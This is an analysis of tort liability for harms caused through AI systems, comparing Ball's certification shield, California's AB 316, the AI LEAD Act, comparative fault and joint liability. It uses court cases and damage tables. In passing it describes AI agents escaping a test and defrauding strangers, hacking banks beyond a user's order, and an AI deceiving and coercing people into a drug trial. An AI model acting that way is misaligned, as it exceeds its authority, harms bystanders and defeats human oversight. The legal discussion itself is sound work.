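In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean W. Ball (2025) proposed a liability shield for AI developers that volunteer for certification. A government commission would license private standards bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would undergo a yearly audit of their safety and security. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

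The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it stopped complying. If the commission revoked a standards body's licence, every developer certified by that body would also lose the protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

Ball's proposed shield would cover only misuse by others. Developers would remain liable in tort for harm from their own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face the following year, so the shield would not have protected OpenAI.

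Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if its neglected lines start a fire, but not for what a customer does with the electricity.

He also thinks that foreseeability cannot limit liability for a technology this general. Intelligence is involved in everything people do, so almost any misuse of artificial intelligence is foreseeable. He imagines a world of ape-like humans in which someone finds a spring whose water gives full human intelligence, and asks whether the finder, if he sells the water, should be liable for everything anyone ever does with intelligence.

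His practical complaints are about the courts:

- Lawyers sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese agent Manus ran partly on a model from the American company Anthropic, so Anthropic would be the easiest target if a business used Manus harmfully, however small its own part.
- Judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive.
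- Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

The spring example is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but not against negligence law, which makes only careless developers pay. The comparison with telephones also fits AI agents poorly, because an agent can pick the victim and plan the fraud, while a telephone line only carries the fraudster's words.

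A reader of Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay on liability raised a more basic objection: when a careless developer's product injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and a liability shield puts it on the bystander, who is less to blame and could have done less to prevent the injury. Ball would presumably answer that audits prevent more injuries than lawsuits do, but nobody can know whether that is true until someone tries replacing lawsuits with audits.

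In that essay, Ball suggested a graded alternative in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. The terms would depend on the degree of risk, so a hospital would get harsher terms than a florist. Bystanders would have no part in the negotiation, so Ball suggested that the contracts could include compensation for third parties.

His 2025 plan also has weaker versions. The full shield might apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The presumption could also replace the shield altogether and cover every tort claim.

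That last version is the most interesting for mixed cases because the court would no longer have to decide whether the user had misused the model. But it may not help developers much. Victims who sue for negligence already have to prove a lack of care, so the presumption would matter mainly where the law would otherwise infer fault or not require it. A California bill, SB 813, contained a similar presumption for certified AI. The bill was in the Senate Appropriations Committee in June 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

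Section 230, which protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, will probably not protect AI developers. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, write that AI companies "likely can't hide behind" it, because it does not cover what a platform itself creates. This is less certain when a chatbot makes a picture from a user's detailed instructions, because the picture is partly the work of both, so Section 230 also has mixed cases. It is hardly relevant when an agent breaks into a bank, because the agent has not posted anything.

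### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars the opposite defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not make that argument. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

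The legislature acted pre-emptively, as the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which this defence had worked. The committee's example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount on a flight to a funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

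The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might use the ban to exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, and the final text of the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) still lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

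The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The bill is simple, but it is less clearly powerful, because the victim still has to prove every element of the claim.

### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal product liability law for AI. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable for a system that is defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

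Two definitions would help victims. "Design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a developer could not defeat a design claim by saying it never designed the behaviour. "Harm" includes financial injury, which would remove one of the main obstacles for people whose only loss is financial.

The bill defines deployers more broadly than the EU AI Act does, and includes people who use a system privately. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and so causes the harm. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case on request if the developer is also being sued and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place.

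The developer has some control over what counts as misuse, because a court infers the intended use from the product's marketing and distribution only when the developer has not specified one. A company could state a use so narrow that much of what its customers do would count as misuse. The benefit would be limited, because the company would still be liable for a defect that was dangerous under foreseeable misuse.

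The bill was introduced on 29 September 2025 and went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced at the end of August 2026. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (February 2026), would make deployers liable for intentional misuse "contrary to the express warranty", which would give the developer's wording even more influence.

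In September 2026, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They evidently did not think that holding users liable should exempt makers, or the reverse. They spoke of misuse, but they also wanted to make companies combat attacks by rogue agents.

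### Who escapes when the user only asks for money

Suppose that in the middle version of the bank story, the user left the agent running overnight. The developer, which holds a certificate under Ball's scheme, could easily have made the agent ask for approval before logging in to a bank. The developer was negligent, but not grossly negligent. The user was also careless.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Developer | User |
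|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the gun statute for AI | Hypothetical; the original is in force for guns | Escapes only if the user committed a crime | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| Ball's safe harbour | Proposal | Escapes if the request counts as misuse | Ordinary negligence law applies |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy | Cannot blame the agent's autonomy |
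| AI LEAD Act | Bill, last listed as introduced | Probably liable | Escapes the federal claim if the developer is sued and can pay |

If an AI statute copied the gun statute, the developer could probably still be held liable. Hacking offences usually require intent, which this user did not have, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime in the legal sense. But suppose a state also made it an offence to leave an agent unsupervised, in order to make users more careful. The user would then have committed a crime by a voluntary act, like the man at the red light in Kansas, and the new offence would have the side effect of releasing the developer from liability.

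Under Ball's plan, the request doesn't look like misuse, because the agent is meant to raise money. But the developer might have forbidden unsupervised use in its terms of service, and could argue that leaving the agent alone overnight was misuse. If the court agreed, the account holders could sue only the user, who may have little money.

AB 316 does not release anyone from liability, though it may not help plaintiffs much. Developers can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. These arguments are nearly the same, so judges will have to work out how they differ.

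The AI LEAD Act is the best of the four for the account holders, because it covers their financial loss and treats the hacking as part of the agent's "design". They would still have to prove a defect or careless design, and the missing approval step is good evidence of both. The user has neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it, so the court would dismiss the user from the federal case. Even telling the agent to "make money by Friday, whatever it takes" might not be intentional misuse. The account holders might be able to sue the user for negligence under state law, which the bill replaces only where the two conflict.

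### Badly drawn lines and missing categories

Legislators could close several of these gaps by redefining the categories without abandoning them. The AI LEAD Act does not hold careless users liable because it lists only modification and intentional misuse, and its sponsors could add negligence. Ball's safe harbour could define misuse as an attempt to cause harm, so that breaching the terms of service would not be enough. Congress could limit the tie-breaker in the gun statute to intentional shootings, which would have let a jury hear the Illinois parents' claim about the warnings.

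No such amendment would help when a serious crime and a serious defect both contribute to the harm. If a man deliberately fires one shot at a rival, and a defect makes the pistol fire ten, killing two bystanders, the shooting is intentional on any definition, so the manufacturer owes nothing for the bystanders' deaths. The same would be true under a misuse shield if a criminal ordered an agent to rob one bank and it robbed ten more. A statute with only two categories ignores a real cause of the harm in such cases, wherever it draws the line.

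Deleting the word "sole" from the gun statute would close this gap without a graded scale, because the crime would then count as a cause without ruling out others. The AI LEAD Act already works this way for developers, since a defect need only be "a proximate cause" of the harm. Gun companies would object that they could no longer get cases involving both a crime and a defect dismissed early, and this is a real drawback. They could keep early dismissal for suits that allege no defect, which is close to the gun statute's stated purpose of protecting companies when the product "functioned as designed and intended".

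That compromise would be harder to apply to AI, because it is often unclear whether a model has functioned as designed. Combining such a shield with the AI LEAD Act's definition of design would backfire. If unexpected behaviour is part of the design, an agent that unexpectedly robs a bank has functioned as designed, and the shield would protect its developer.

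## Dividing damages by percentage

For most of American history, courts followed the rule of contributory negligence, under which an injured person who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. Nearly every state has since replaced it with comparative fault, which reduces damages in proportion to the victim's share of the responsibility. This change is the closest tort law has come to testing graded dimensions, and economists and lawyers have studied its effects on lawsuits, juries and accidents.

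A court can divide damages more easily when both parties were careless. When a user orders an AI agent to rob a bank, the court has to compare the developer's carelessness with the user's deliberate crime. The victims also need someone who can pay the share that the court assigns to the criminal.

### From nothing to a proportion

Suppose a man takes a dangerous dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice, although the label on the bottle warned against it. His losses are $100,000, and a jury finds both him and the developer careless. If D is the whole loss and v is the victim's share of the responsibility, then under comparative fault he receives:

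award = D × (1 − v)

States that apply this formula whenever the victim's share of the fault is below 100% have the "pure" version. Under the 50% rule, the formula applies only up to a share of 50%, and a victim with a larger share gets nothing.

| The man's share | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative fault | 50 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
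| 51% | $0 | $49,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

A developer that took proper care pays nothing under any of the three rules, so the percentages matter only after a court has found that the developer failed to take proper care.

The number of states using the old rule fell from forty-four to seven in what Arthur Best, in *Impediments to Reasonable Tort Reform* (2007), calls an "avalanche" of reform. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) counted twelve states with pure comparative negligence and thirty-two with a bar on recovery at or just below 50%.

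One reason for the change was that judges had softened the old rule with exceptions. For example, a careless victim could still recover if the defendant had been grossly negligent or had had the last clear chance to avoid the accident. According to De Mot, Faure and Klick, in *Judicial Expediency and Negligence Rules*, these exceptions led to many appeals because courts could not define "slight", "ordinary" and "gross" negligence clearly enough. Dividing damages by percentage gave the losing party less reason to appeal. They quote a Michigan judge who thought it "undoubtedly more compelling to appeal when you have been awarded nothing". In their statistical analysis, states whose appeals courts had faster-growing caseloads made the switch sooner.

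A statute that divides AI incidents into misuse and malfunction would probably accumulate exceptions in the same way. But the 50 per cent rule shows that a graded scale does not remove the problem if the law adds a cut-off. California's Supreme Court chose the pure version partly because Wisconsin's cut-off had led to many appeals over whether the victim's negligence equalled the defendant's.

Juries also seem to adjust their percentages to avoid the cut-off. Best and Donohue compared 823 jury trials from 2001 and 2005, 388 of them in states with the pure version and 435 in states with the 50 per cent rule.

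| Share that the jury gave the victim | Pure version | 50 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% of trials | 52.0% of trials |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Some of the gap in the last row must come from victims who did not sue because they expected to be assigned a high share of the blame. Those missing lawsuits cannot explain why juries under the 50 per cent rule so often set the victim's share just low enough for the victim to be paid. In nearly all of these states, the jury knew that a victim whose share was above 50 per cent would get nothing. If a statute released a developer from liability whenever the user's share passed some threshold, juries would probably often set the share just below it.

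De Mot's *Comparative versus Contributory Negligence* shows that grading fault doesn't necessarily make trials more expensive, even though the court has to decide how careless each party was and not just whether it was careless. The rule also changes how much a party gains by winning each argument. Suppose the developer was certainly careless, and the two sides would share the $100,000 equally if the victim was careless too. Better lawyers could raise the victim's chance of being cleared from 20% to 50%. This is worth $30,000 to him under the old rule but only $15,000 under comparative fault, so he will spend less on it. But if the victim was certainly careless, evidence against the developer is worthless to him under the old rule and worth paying for under comparative fault. De Mot's model therefore predicts savings mainly where the developer was much more at fault than the victim.

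### What happened after the switch

The clearest effect of the change was more litigation. Low and Smith (1995), in *Decisions to Retain Attorneys and File Lawsuits*, analysed a large sample of injury claims from car accidents, made while some states still used contributory negligence. They estimated that an average claimant had a 36.0% chance of hiring a lawyer under contributory negligence and a 47.3% chance under comparative fault. The chance of both hiring a lawyer and filing a lawsuit was 12.5% under contributory negligence and 21.2% under comparative fault, or about 70% higher. Awards were also higher under comparative fault.

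Awards rose less than the formula would suggest. Shanley (1985), in *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior*, studied 675 car-accident trials in San Francisco in the 1970s, about half under contributory negligence and half under comparative negligence. Juries followed neither rule strictly, so the change in the law had less effect than if they had, though more than conventional wisdom predicted.

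The evidence on safety is much less clear. White (1989), in *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules*, modeled drivers who do not know in advance whether they will injure someone or be injured, and who are unsure how a court will judge them. She tested the model on rear-end collisions that had gone to court. Her results suggest that drivers had less incentive to take care under comparative fault than under the old rule, and less than would be economically efficient.

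White's finding is a reason not to assume that a fairer division of damages also prevents accidents. But she studied only accidents that led to litigation, and Low and Smith's figures imply that the new rule changed which accidents did. If careless victims began to sue because they could now win some damages, litigated accidents would involve more carelessness even if nobody drove differently.

Other studies do not settle the matter. Sloan, Reilly and Schenzler (1995) used surveys of self-reported drinking from 1989 and 1990 and found that the switch to comparative fault increased binge drinking. But according to Liao and White (2002), in *No-Fault for Motor Vehicles*, a study the three had published a year earlier used data from US states for 1982 to 1990 and found no significant difference in fatal accidents between the two rules. De Mot mentions another study that linked comparative fault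 to higher insurance premiums but did not check whether the cause was more accidents or more claims. Low and Smith's results make an increase in claims a plausible explanation.

The findings about lawsuits and juries are the most useful for AI. A legislature that replaced a shield for misuse with damages divided by percentage should expect more claims, because people who now have no case could recover part of their damages. It should also expect juries to consider how the percentages they assign will affect the outcome.

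The findings about care are harder to apply to AI. Two drivers are in roughly the same position, and either could be hurt. An AI developer is never the injured party in a conversation with its chatbot, and it can learn from thousands of claims what a typical share of damages costs. Many victims of AI agents are also strangers, such as the account holders in the bank story, who did nothing careless and could not have prevented the theft, so comparative fault between victim and defendant is irrelevant to them.

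The version of comparative fault a state uses matters a great deal to a user harmed by a chatbot. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company blamed a boy's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. California has the pure version, so even a jury that accepted much of this argument could award the family part of the damages. Texas and Illinois bar recovery when the injured person is more than 50 per cent at fault, so assigning the boy a 51 per cent share there would end the claim.

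### Carelessness and crime on one scale

The best-known attempt to divide responsibility between a careless party and deliberate criminals followed the first attack on the World Trade Center. On 26 February 1993, terrorists set off a van bomb in the public garage under the towers, killing six people and injuring about a thousand. The towers belonged to the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a public body. One of its internal reports had warned of exactly this kind of attack in 1985 and recommended closing the garage to the public, but the Port Authority kept it open.

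In 2005 a New York jury assigned the Port Authority 68% of the responsibility for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the bombers 32%. An intermediate appeals court upheld the percentages in 2008. In 2011 the state's highest court threw out the verdict by four votes to three because it considered security decisions at the site a governmental function, for which the Port Authority was immune from suit. It therefore did not decide whether a careless owner can be more responsible than a bomber. A private AI developer would not have this immunity.

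Many people find the percentages absurd, since the bombers meant to kill and the Port Authority only failed to stop them. The legal form of this objection is that a deliberate crime far outweighs carelessness, and defendants and victims use it for opposite purposes. Defendants argue that a jury must have made a mistake if it gives a careless party most of the responsibility. Victims argue that juries will usually give the criminal nearly all of it, so a landlord or garage owner who ignored the danger of crime will pay almost nothing.

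The Louisiana Supreme Court accepted the victims' argument in *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates* (1994), in which a tenant sued her landlord over a rape in her apartment. The court refused to compare the landlord's fault with the rapist's because it expected any rational juror to assign most of the fault to the rapist, which would reduce the landlord's incentive to protect tenants. The Tennessee Supreme Court took the same position in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), about a psychiatrist whose patient attacked a nurse. It reasoned that defendants should not be able to reduce what they owe by blaming the very crime they had a duty to guard against.

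The New York court rejected the defendants' version of this objection and upheld the 68%. It thought a jury could fairly assign most of the responsibility to a party whose carelessness had done so much to make the attack possible. This seems right if the percentages measure how much each party's conduct contributed to the harm and how clearly that party was warned, but not if they measure how wicked each party was.

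The other objection is that carelessness and intent are different in kind and have no common scale. An AI developer that skipped a safety test made a bad decision about risk, while the user who ordered the theft intended to take the money. It is not obvious what percentage of the damages each should pay.

In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California appeals court accepted a division of fault between a deliberate attacker and a careless bar. The jury had assigned 75% of the fault for an assault in the bar's car park to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. If courts refused to compare deliberate and careless fault, the bar would have to pay the attacker's share as well as its own, which it would not have to do if the attacker had only been careless. The court saw no sense in making a careless party pay more because someone else behaved worse.

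In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could reduce damages by the driver's share of responsibility, even though the manufacturer's liability for a defect did not depend on fault. The driver died after his car hit a barrier and the door came open, allegedly because of a badly designed latch. There was evidence that he was drunk and had not fastened his seat belt. The case combined misuse and malfunction, and the court did not have to choose between them.

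These replies show that juries can produce a number and that refusing to produce one has strange results, but not that the number is right. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, juries should consider both a party's state of mind and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. In the garage case, the first factor supports a larger share for the bombers, and the second may support a larger share for the Port Authority. No rule fixes how to weigh the two factors, so another careful jury might have chosen 40% instead of 68%.

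This difficulty arises only when the user in the bank story orders the hacking, because the jury then has to weigh the developer's missing safeguards against a crime. When the user only asks for money, both the user and the developer were at most careless, and juries routinely compare two kinds of carelessness. Percentages therefore work best in the case that is hardest to classify as misuse or malfunction.

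### The Autopilot verdict

The closest case so far involving a machine is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

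Tesla said that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, and that no car could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible.

The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and do not depend on its percentage of fault. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million.

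The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the court to overturn the verdict and reject what the Chamber sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

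Tesla's supporters have also used the percentage to argue against the punitive damages. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the group's lawyer argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This argument is weak, though there may be good ones against the award. Tesla's 33% share shows how its conduct compared with McGee's, not how bad that conduct was. If McGee had also been drunk, Tesla's share would presumably have been smaller, even though its conduct would have been the same.

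The percentage could still affect the punitive damages indirectly. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the $200 million in punitive damages to about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, but would not reduce them if it were based on the victims' whole loss, because the limit would then be about $387 million.

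For AI agents, the verdict shows that a jury can find both a user who misused a system and the company that designed it badly responsible for the same crash. It does not show how a jury would weigh bad design against a user's deliberate crime, because McGee was only careless. A single verdict under appeal also cannot predict what share of damages a developer should expect to pay.

### When one party cannot pay

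McGee's 67% came to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. He had settled with the victims before the trial. Tesla did not have to cover the rest of his share, because Florida has several liability, under which each party pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected their whole loss from Tesla, minus whatever McGee had already paid, and Tesla would have had to try to recover his share from him.

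Most American states have moved away from full joint and several liability. According to Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, the usual reform makes a party liable for the whole sum only if it bears some minimum share of the blame, commonly 50%. New York applies such a rule to damages for pain and suffering. Because the jury in the World Trade Center case put 68% of the blame on the Port Authority, the Port Authority would have had to pay the bombers' share of those damages too.

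Suppose a user orders an agent to hack into accounts, the agent steals $1 million, and a court finds both the user and the developer liable. The user has only $20,000 left. The table shows how much the account holders would receive in total.

| Developer's share | Several liability | Joint liability only above 50% | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $320,000 | $320,000 | $1,000,000 |
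| 45% | $470,000 | $470,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 60% | $620,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under several liability, the account holders would gain $300,000 if their lawyers got the developer's share raised from 30% to 60%. Changing to joint and several liability would gain them $680,000 even if the share stayed at 30%. Under a shield that treated the theft as misuse and excused the developer, they would get only the user's $20,000. Replacing the shield with percentages would get them another $300,000, but more than two-thirds of their loss would remain unpaid.

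If the user were a bank or a large company that could pay its share, the account holders would receive the full $1 million under all three rules, and the percentages would matter only to the defendants. But the user of an AI system will often be an anonymous criminal or a private person with modest savings, so the choice between several and joint liability will often matter most.

Joint liability can be hard on developers. In this example, a company with 30% of the responsibility would pay 98% of the loss, with little hope of recovering what it paid beyond its share. The rule also strengthens Ball's complaint that lawyers sue whoever has the most money.

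There is also some evidence that limiting joint liability did not make people less safe. Carvell and colleagues compared accidental death rates across US states from 1981 to 2004, leaving out car accidents and illegal drug overdoses. Death rates fell after states limited joint and several liability, and the effect grew over time. They found no such effect two years before a reform, which makes it less likely that they had merely picked up an existing trend. However, an earlier study they cite found no significant effect, and they attribute the difference mainly to how that study treated drug overdoses and state trends. How potential defendants respond depends on whether one party's precautions can replace the other's, and that may be quite different for AI developers and their users than for landlords or builders.

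A compromise is to make the developer cover the user's unpaid share only when the developer was at fault for failing to guard against that kind of misuse. The Restatement has a similar rule for parties who fail to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm. A developer that released an agent without any check on bank logins would pay the full $1 million, while one whose fault had little to do with theft would pay only its percentage. Lawyers would argue about which faults count, especially since almost any missing safeguard in a general-purpose agent can be described as a failure to prevent some crime.

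The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product does not fall because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. If a criminal uses a defective agent to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, the manufacturer owes the family full compensation, even if most people would blame the criminal far more. The victim's own fault can still reduce the damages, such as carelessly failing to install a security update.

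Under Article 13, a court does not have to compare the roles of the crime and the defect before the victim is paid. It can do so later, when the manufacturer tries to recover money from the criminal under national law. A wrong percentage would then cost the manufacturer, not the victim. This avoids much of the trouble American courts have had in dividing fault between careless landlords and violent criminals.

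It also makes the finding of a defect more important. A manufacturer whose product had a minor flaw owes all the damages if the court calls the flaw a defect, and nothing under the Directive if it does not. American juries have adjusted their percentages to avoid results they found too harsh, and European judges may feel similar pressure when they decide whether a small weakness that a determined criminal exploited was a defect.

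## How each rule changes what developers, users and insurers do

The percentages of liability that a court assigns after a harm also affect what people do beforehand, because a developer that expects to pay for a theft has a reason to prevent it. Often either the developer or the user could prevent a harm by an AI agent. The developer can build in a check on bank logins, and the user can watch the agent or choose not to order a crime. A rule that makes one of them careful may give the other little reason to take care. Insurance complicates this because either party may be able to pass its share of the risk to an insurer.

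### When it is enough to make the user pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) presents an economic model of this problem, with guns as one of its main examples. In the model, manufacturers compete on price and safety. Customers can see how safe a product is before they buy it, and then decide how carefully to use it. Safer products and more careful use each make it less likely that a stranger will be injured.

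Hay and Spier show that if customers can pay for all the harm they cause, only the customers should be liable. Customers will then use the product carefully and pay extra for safety features that reduce the damages they expect to owe, so manufacturers will supply those features without the threat of a lawsuit.

The argument fails if customers are judgment-proof. Someone with $50,000 in assets has no more to lose by causing a $10 million injury than by causing a $50,000 one. Such a customer is too careless, buys too much of the product and will not pay for features that mainly protect strangers. Competing manufacturers then meet this demand with cheap, dangerous products.

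In that case, Hay and Spier would make the customer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. The manufacturer then has the right incentive to make the product safe, and the price rises to reflect the remaining danger, but the customer is still too careless. Hay and Spier note that a rich customer behaves similarly if the victim probably can't hold them responsible. This would apply to a rich, anonymous user who orders an agent to hack a bank.

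Making manufacturers pay the damages that customers can't pay can leave society worse off when customers differ in how much harm they cause and how much they value the product. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred customers, 99 are harmless and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If the manufacturer has to pay, it must charge everyone $13. That is one cent more than the product is worth to the harmless customers, so they stop buying, and the price rises to $310 for the one dangerous customer. The net benefit to society falls from about $296 per hundred customers to one cent.

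These numbers are extreme, and the result reverses if higher prices mostly drive away the dangerous customers. The example also assumes that the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers often can. As Ramakrishnan points out, such a developer can monitor requests, suspend accounts and offer risky functions only to customers it trusts. A developer that publishes its model's weights has little more control than a gun manufacturer does.

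### A safeguard that is worth buying

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a user will order an agent to hack into bank accounts and steal $10 million. The developer could install a login check for $200,000, which would cut the chance to 2%. The expected benefit is:

(0.05 − 0.02) × $10,000,000 = $300,000

The check is therefore worth buying. The user has $50,000, and the law lets the account holders recover financial losses. A developer that cares only about money will compare the cost of the check with how much it reduces the developer's own expected payments.

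| Who pays for the theft | What the check saves the developer | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user, because it was misuse | Nothing | No |
| Only the developer, even without fault | $300,000 | Yes |
| The developer pays a fixed share *s* | *s* × $300,000 | Only if *s* is above two-thirds |
| The developer pays a share *s*, but only if the check is missing | *s* × $500,000 | Only if *s* is above 0.4 |
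| Joint and several liability | $298,500 | Yes |

In the first row, the user might pay more for a safer agent, but the check reduces the user's expected loss by only $1,500 (3% of $50,000), and a user planning a theft would prefer an agent without the check.

The third and fourth rows differ in whether a developer that bought the check still pays if a theft happens. Under a fixed share, it still pays its percentage, so the check saves it only that percentage of the $300,000. If it owes the share only when the check is missing, buying the check removes its whole expected payment of *s* × 5% × $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer has to cover everything except the user's $50,000, and the table assumes that it must do so even if it bought the check.

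Leaving aside punitive damages, a 33% share like the one the jury gave Tesla would be too small in both middle rows. A law that replaced a misuse shield with percentage shares might therefore get the victims some money without preventing any thefts.

### When each party waits for the other

Fixed shares can even deter less than making either party pay for everything. Suppose the user is now a large company that can pay its debts. It could spend $200,000 to have an employee watch the agent, which would also cut the risk from 5% to 2%. Only one of the two precautions is needed.

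If the user alone is liable, it will spend $200,000 on watching the agent because this saves it $300,000 in damages. If the developer alone is liable, it will install the check for the same reason. But if each owes half of the damages whatever precautions it took, each would save only $150,000 by spending $200,000, so neither takes precautions and the risk stays at 5%. The same happens whenever the developer's share is between one-third and two-thirds.

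A contract could solve this. The developer could install the check and raise its price by a little over $50,000, and the user would gladly pay because its own expected damages would fall by $150,000. Hay and Spier's market works this way, but it requires customers who can judge the safeguard's quality, and few can test how well an agent resists criminal orders.

The problem also disappears if each party owes its share only when it neglected its own precaution. A party with more than 40% of the responsibility then has a reason to act if it expects the other not to. Since the two shares add up to 100%, at least one party is always above 40%. American comparative fault works roughly like this, because a developer that took proper care owes nothing. A new law that made a careful developer pay half the damages merely because its agent scored high on autonomy would bring the problem back. This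 is a good reason to use graded scales to divide damages between careless parties, but not as a substitute for asking whether they were careless.

This assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, that the check does not make the agent less useful and that every theft leads to a successful claim. If victims recovered their losses in only 60% of cases, the check would save even a fully liable developer only $180,000, so the developer would not buy it. Fear of bad publicity gives developers another reason to buy the check, and for a well-known company it may matter more than the damages.

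### When the developer cannot pay either

Developers can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table add the cost of each programme to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to society |
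|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it can lose no more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, since extra precautions can free the developer from liability altogether. This is true of the advanced programme if courts would accept it as reasonable care. The developer would then pay $50 million for the programme and avoid liability, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic one.

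He also says that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this. The programme costs $200 million, while a developer that did nothing would expect to lose $100 million. A rule that puts only the company's assets at risk therefore can't make the programme profitable.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) instead proposes making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

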